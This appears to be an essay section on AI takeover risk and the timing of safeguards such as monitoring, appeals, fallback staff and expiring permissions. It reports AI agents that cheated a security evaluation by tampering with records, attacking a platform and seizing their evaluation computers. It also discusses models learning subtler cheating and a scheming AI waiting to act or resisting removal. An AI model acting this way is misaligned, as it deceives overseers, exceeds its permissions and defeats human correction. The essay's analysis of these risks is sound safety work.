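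A commenter on Carlsmith's post thought that the most likely route to disaster begins before any AI could win a fight, when AI's usefulness displaces human control. The commenter would call it a critical try whenever people start a process that might well go badly and that they can't or won't stop. This definition suits a gradual handoff better, because a company that can't do without its AI won't stop using it, even if the AI would be easy to switch off.

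### Sixty buttons

In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano rejected the idea that people get only a single try. He imagined them pressing a new button every day. A mistake would make them very unhappy that day, but it wouldn't end the world until perhaps the 60th press. By then they would have seen many systems go wrong and learned how those systems work. He put the chance that the developer of human-level AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at about a quarter, and thought others might say two-thirds.

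Even a slow transition leaves less time than it seems to. Christiano used the term to mean perhaps two years between AI having a very significant economic impact and AI doing literally everything. If people press sixty buttons in those two years, they press one about every 12 days. If investigators need three months to work out why something failed, people will have pressed about seven more buttons before they can use the lesson.

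Small risks also add up. For illustration, suppose that each of 60 steps has a 1 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable error, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or about 45 percent, although no single step looks reckless. Now suppose that people learn as they go, so that the risk falls by a twentieth of its value at each step, from 1 percent to 0.95 percent and so on. The total is then about 17 percent, and it would stay below 19 percent even if the steps never ended. But if stronger AI makes each step a twentieth riskier than the last, the total is about 98 percent, and the 60th step alone carries a risk of nearly 18 percent. Whether the risk is rising or falling matters far more here than whether it starts at 1 percent or 2.

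The calculation treats the steps as independent. If the 1 percent reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a bridge can carry a lorry, the first safe crossing shows that it can, and the total risk stays at 1 percent. A scheming AI might behave well for 59 steps and act against humans on the 60th, when it could win, so the average risk per step would not show how dangerous the 60th was.

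The calculation also leaves out the harm from mistakes that humanity would survive. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, and that humanity can't take many losses of 20 percent before it has no potential left. Ten successive losses of that size would leave about 11 percent of the original potential.

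### Do small failures teach enough?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a detailed case for learning along the way in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). If AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy, he argued, it should fail in small ways before it can fail catastrophically. People could see trends coming and prepare institutions for them. They could also test safety methods on crude systems and adjust them for better ones, with help from AI tools. He accepted that foresight isn't enough, since governments have long known about climate change without stopping it, but he thought people are much better off than if the climate had changed overnight. He put the chance of a very large, sudden jump in AI's abilities below 10 percent, though he called the number somewhat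 made up.

One objection is that a clever AI would hide its deception until it could succeed. Garfinkel answered that less competent AIs would try first and get caught. He mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be doing its task.

A much more serious example occurred in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security cheated to get a good score. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), they tampered with records, attacked the platform Hugging Face, and ended up taking over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. Christiano and Wiblin explain in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally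 sounds the alarm* (2026) that the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says the harm from such incidents has so far been very small, but that the same behaviour in very powerful AI might do irreversible harm.

Garfinkel was therefore right that small failures would come first, but people may not be able to learn the right lesson from them. Christiano and Wiblin say that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead. If that happens, fixing one small failure also removes some of the evidence that would have revealed the next.

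Yudkowsky returned to the argument in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. His examples include the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to receive software updates on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna at its relay, so they could never send another. He also discusses France's Maginot Line. French soldiers could lose many skirmishes and learn from each, but France couldn't lose the war in 1940 and try again with better forts. Yudkowsky considers it a fallacy to conclude that people can retry a whole project because they can survive mistakes in its parts.

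Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers give top priority to safeguards that let them correct course after building or deploying a misaligned model. NASA's engineers had such a safeguard in the Viking example, but it failed because a repair damaged the means of making further repairs. Developers should still build these safeguards, but they need more than one, and the AI they are correcting shouldn't be able to alter any of them.

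In the replies to Yudkowsky's essay, people quoted Christiano's 2022 complaint that Yudkowsky blurs the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about it beforehand. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the dispute is about whether people will learn enough. One reader observed that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and succeeded. Another treated the question as one of control theory, in which a system is lost if it drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. This framing is probably the most useful, because people can survive sixty buttons only if they correct mistakes faster than they make new ones.

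The same discussion distinguished critical tries from time limits. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years. If people can launch a mission to deflect it, see what happens and perhaps launch another, they mainly face a time limit. If they instead build a shield close to the Earth, they face a critical try, because they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives. Safeguards for AI differ in the same way. Officials can test an appeals process on the first wrong decision, but they can't fully test a defence against an AI that could take over until such an AI exists.

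Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks alignment research is mostly in the shield's position. He told Reed (2026) that he expects a "phase shift" when AI goes from human level to superintelligence, and that developers have no data from after it. He recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racism when it answered factual questions but wrote horribly racist poems when the team also trained it to write poetry. DeepMind could correct Sparrow, just as a developer whose experiment produces a weak model can try again, but a serious enough alignment failure might leave nobody able to do so.

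Sparrow was a weak model by present standards, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. He also thinks the companies' safety plans could work. But he objects that nobody has a strong argument that they will, and he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20 years.

Christiano had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but he now expects much less time than that view might suggest. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a material risk within 6 to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member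 says* (2026). By a takeover he means that AIs pursuing their own goals decide what happens in the world, and that a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US army. He would put the chance at roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could, but he expects the real risk to be much lower because he thinks they won't go that fast.

Christiano stresses that any number is a subjective opinion. In September, he estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, Infobae reports. These estimates imply that the risk rises, because three years at 4 percent each would give only about 11.5 percent. To reach 15 percent, the second and third years would have to average nearly 6 percent each. People might press more buttons each year, or each press might become more dangerous. Either way, Christiano, who proposed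 the sixty buttons, doesn't seem to expect learning to reduce the risk over the next three years.

### Counting back from the last affordable date

People also have to allow for the time it takes to build a safeguard. For illustration, suppose that a government department has given some of its work to AI, and that the cost of taking it back doubles every six months. The department could bear up to 16 times today's cost. Since 16 is four doublings, it can recover control until month 24. If a safeguard takes 9 months to build and 6 to test, the department has to start by month

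24 − 9 − 6 = 9.

At that point, taking the work back would cost less than three times as much as today, so few people would feel any urgency. A law that takes effect in month 36 comes a year too late, when the cost has reached 64 times today's. Delays of this length are common. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. A delay that long would use up two-thirds of the department's 24 months.

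The result depends heavily on how fast the cost doubles, which nobody seems to have measured in a real handoff. If it doubles every four months, the department can recover control only until month 16 and has to start building in month 1. If it doubles every year, the department can wait until month 33 to start building. Being willing to pay more helps much less, since doubling the limit from 16 to 32 times today's cost gains only six months.

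The example also leaves out sudden changes. The cost could jump when the last experienced official retires, or when the department scraps its old computer system. A bad accident might persuade voters to pay far more than 16 times today's cost. If the test shows that the safeguard doesn't work, each month of repairs would move the starting date a month earlier. The calculation also assumes that the AI would accept removal. An AI that resisted could make removal impossible, perhaps well before month 24. A late law could still be worth passing, since it might prevent further handoffs even if it couldn't reverse the first one.

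### Five safeguards and their deadlines

A single deadline for "AI safety" would be misleading, because some safeguards are useless if they are even a day late, while people can improve others over time.

| Safeguard | When it has to work | The problem if it comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests | Before the AI could do grave harm, and before it helps train its successor | Nobody may be able to act on a bad result |
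| Monitoring | Before the AI starts, so that there is a record of how well people did the work | Nobody can tell whether the work has got worse |
| Appeal rights | Before a decision takes effect without a human signature | People have already lost money or housing, and the records may be gone |
| Fallback staff | Before the experienced people leave | Beginners have nobody to teach them |
| Expiry dates | In the vote or contract that first grants the power | Someone has to win a new vote to take the power away |

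It is hard to know in advance when alignment tests must be ready. While an AI is weak, its developer can argue that it couldn't do much harm even if it tried. Carlsmith expects many near-term safety arguments to rely on claims like this, and notes that relying on one is itself a critical try, since the claim might be wrong. Developers therefore need good capability tests first, and good alignment tests by the time the capability results stop being reassuring. That time may be close, since most of Anthropic's autonomy tests are already too easy for its models.

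Monitoring has to show people the right number in time for them to use it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described how this failed at Chernobyl. Before the accident, at least two people had worked out how that type of reactor could explode, and the manuals strictly forbade operators to let it get close to those conditions. But the control system didn't display the key value, so somebody had to calculate it on a computer in a separate building. A rule that officials must keep control over an AI's decisions has the same defect if nobody counts how often they overrule it.

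Appeals are the safeguard most like Christiano's buttons. One wrong parking fine harms one driver, and officials can refund it and improve the process afterwards. But Robodebt kept producing unlawful debts because successful appeals didn't bind the system. People need a right to appeal from the first case, and the rule that makes the results binding must be in place before the same mistake reaches thousands of people.

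Fallback staff take the longest to replace. Suppose an agency has 40 officers who can decide cases without AI and would need 20 of them in an emergency. If four retire each year and aren't replaced, it will be down to 20 after five years. If a new officer needs two years of training, the agency has to start recruiting by the end of year three, when it still has 28 experienced officers and the AI is probably working well. A finance minister looking for savings would find it hard to justify spending money on trainees at that point.

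The ability to stop AI development must also be in place before it is needed. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until the security, governance and risk management exist that would let them slow down later, when it matters most. Irving also wants a slowdown now. He would like governments to be ready for a temporary pause of at least a few months when a company is about to train a really dangerous model. Developers could use the pause to move staff to safety work and to run safer training methods that might be 2 to 10 times slower. Amodei's proposed waiting period would instead begin after training. Irving thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially if they agreed, which makes a slowdown easier to arrange than most international agreements, though they would still have to negotiate it in advance.

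### Permissions that lapse

When control passes to AI gradually, nobody may ever have to approve it. An expiry date on the AI's access forces somebody to decide whether to renew it. If a charity's trustees let an AI pay bills for one year, its access ends on a known date unless they vote again. Without an expiry date, the AI would keep its access if the trustees did nothing.

Expiry dates can help even where nobody formally gave the AI any authority. In the Lyon hospital, where doctors sign every discharge but no longer disagree with the AI, there is no formal permission to withdraw. But the hospital's contract with the AI's supplier could expire every two years, and the board could refuse to renew it without evidence that the doctors still exercise judgment.

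How often a permission lapses also matters. In the example of the government department, a permission that lapsed every year would come up for renewal in month 12, when reversal would cost four times what it does today, and again in month 24, on the last day the department could afford reversal. A permission that lapsed every six months would come up for renewal three times before that day.

Staged trials also add decisions, by giving the AI more cases only after it has performed well on fewer. The housing agency that decides 200,000 applications a year might give the AI 2,000 cases, then 20,000, then all of them. If the AI makes no serious errors in the first 2,000, the agency can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 3 in 2,000. That would still allow up to 300 serious errors a year once the AI decides every case, so the second stage is worth having.

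That reasoning assumes that the AI behaves the same way at every stage, which a scheming AI might not. Scale can also produce surprises without any deception. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers had earlier tests and well-established physics to guide them, but one of the bomb's ingredients reacted in a way they hadn't allowed for.

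Both methods lose their value when renewal becomes routine. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. Some of those renewals may have been justified, but the expiry date did little to make presidents consider ending the emergency.

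Renewing an AI's permission could become routine even faster. If an agency has dismissed the officers who did the work, letting the permission lapse would mean nobody gets housing support, so the minister will renew it regardless of the evidence. An expiry date is therefore an effective check only if the agency keeps fallback staff. It also depends on where the evidence comes from, because a minister who reads only the AI's own report has little reason to refuse. Asking for approval more often can make things worse, as it did with Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen.

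Some simple rules would make it harder to renew a permission without scrutiny. The agency could let people who didn't grant the original permission decide whether to renew it. It could plant errors before each renewal and publish how many its staff caught. Or the permission could shrink by a fifth each time unless the agency produced new evidence, which would make refusal less drastic and keep some officers in practice. A staged trial needs a written stopping rule before it begins. Otherwise, an agency that has already announced a launch date is likely to judge the results good enough.

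None of these rules would remove an AI that was able to ignore them. Expiry dates and trials work well for parking fines and housing support, where the AI cannot hold on to its authority. They are much less useful after a large trust-handoff, because the AI would then have to cooperate in letting its permission lapse.

### Handing over under doubt

Kokotajlo predicts in *Types of Handoff to AIs* that powerful people will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. This might lead to a period with the disadvantages of both. Superhuman AIs would control their own datacentres and have permission to improve themselves, so they could take over if they wanted to. Meanwhile, people would still insist on approving decisions that the AIs could make much better and faster, so problems that the AIs could have solved would remain.

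If he is right, safeguards against trusting AI too early need to come sooner than most people would think necessary, and some forms of human approval should eventually end. An expiry date could help end them too. A rule requiring a human signature could lapse unless somebody shows that the signers still catch mistakes. Legislators might reasonably want to keep the signature anyway for a nuclear launch or a criminal conviction.

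As a first approximation, Kokotajlo thinks people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt objected that it could very plausibly be a good idea to hand over trust while there is still a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. Suppose a government puts the chance that its AI is scheming at 30 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe without that AI's help, perhaps from a rival's more dangerous AI, at 40 percent. If those were its only options and the outcomes were equally bad, it should hand over trust.

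One reply urged people to "hold the line" and not normalise trusting untrustworthy AIs, arguing that something isn't reasonable just because it will probably happen. Kokotajlo's post had already conceded that the alternatives might be worse, and another reply suggested that the two sides didn't disagree much in substance.

They do differ on what people should say in advance, and that could change the risks. Much of the government's 40 percent is the chance that a rival will hand over to a badly aligned AI, and the rival may be making the same calculation. If both announce that a 30 percent risk is acceptable in an emergency, each gives the other more reason to believe that the emergency has arrived. The example also leaves out the option of waiting. If six months of further testing and alignment work would cut the chance of scheming from 30 to 15 percent, and the wait carried a 5 percent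 risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 19 percent, lower than for either original option.

Greenblatt's argument is strongest when there is no way to gain more time. Handing off control without adequate safeguards may be justified in that situation, but this doesn't excuse failing to prepare them earlier. The reply about normalisation is good guidance for governments and companies that still have time, but not for a government that really does face a choice between 30 and 40 percent.

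On Christiano's view, safeguards against handing over control in desperation have to work even earlier, before anyone trains the AI that would make people desperate. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), he told Patel that people should keep building AI separate from deciding whether to let AIs inherit the world. He thought societies needed several generations for that decision, while companies would build the technology in years. He therefore favored building only AI to which people can delegate particular tasks, even running companies or fighting wars, without settling humanity's future, and opposed building any AI that people could cope with only by handing the world over to it. He also didn't want a single company to make that choice, including Anthropic, for which he was then helping to choose board members.

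One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued against waiting forever, because humans keep acquiring more powerful weapons and would probably destroy civilisation if they stayed in charge for another few hundred years. By the same arithmetic as for the sixty buttons, a risk of 0.2 percent a year comes to about 45 percent over 300 years, but only 0.4 percent over two years. The danger from human weapons is therefore a reason to consider handing over decisions at some point in the next few centuries, but hardly a reason to trust a doubtful AI now instead of testing it for two more years.
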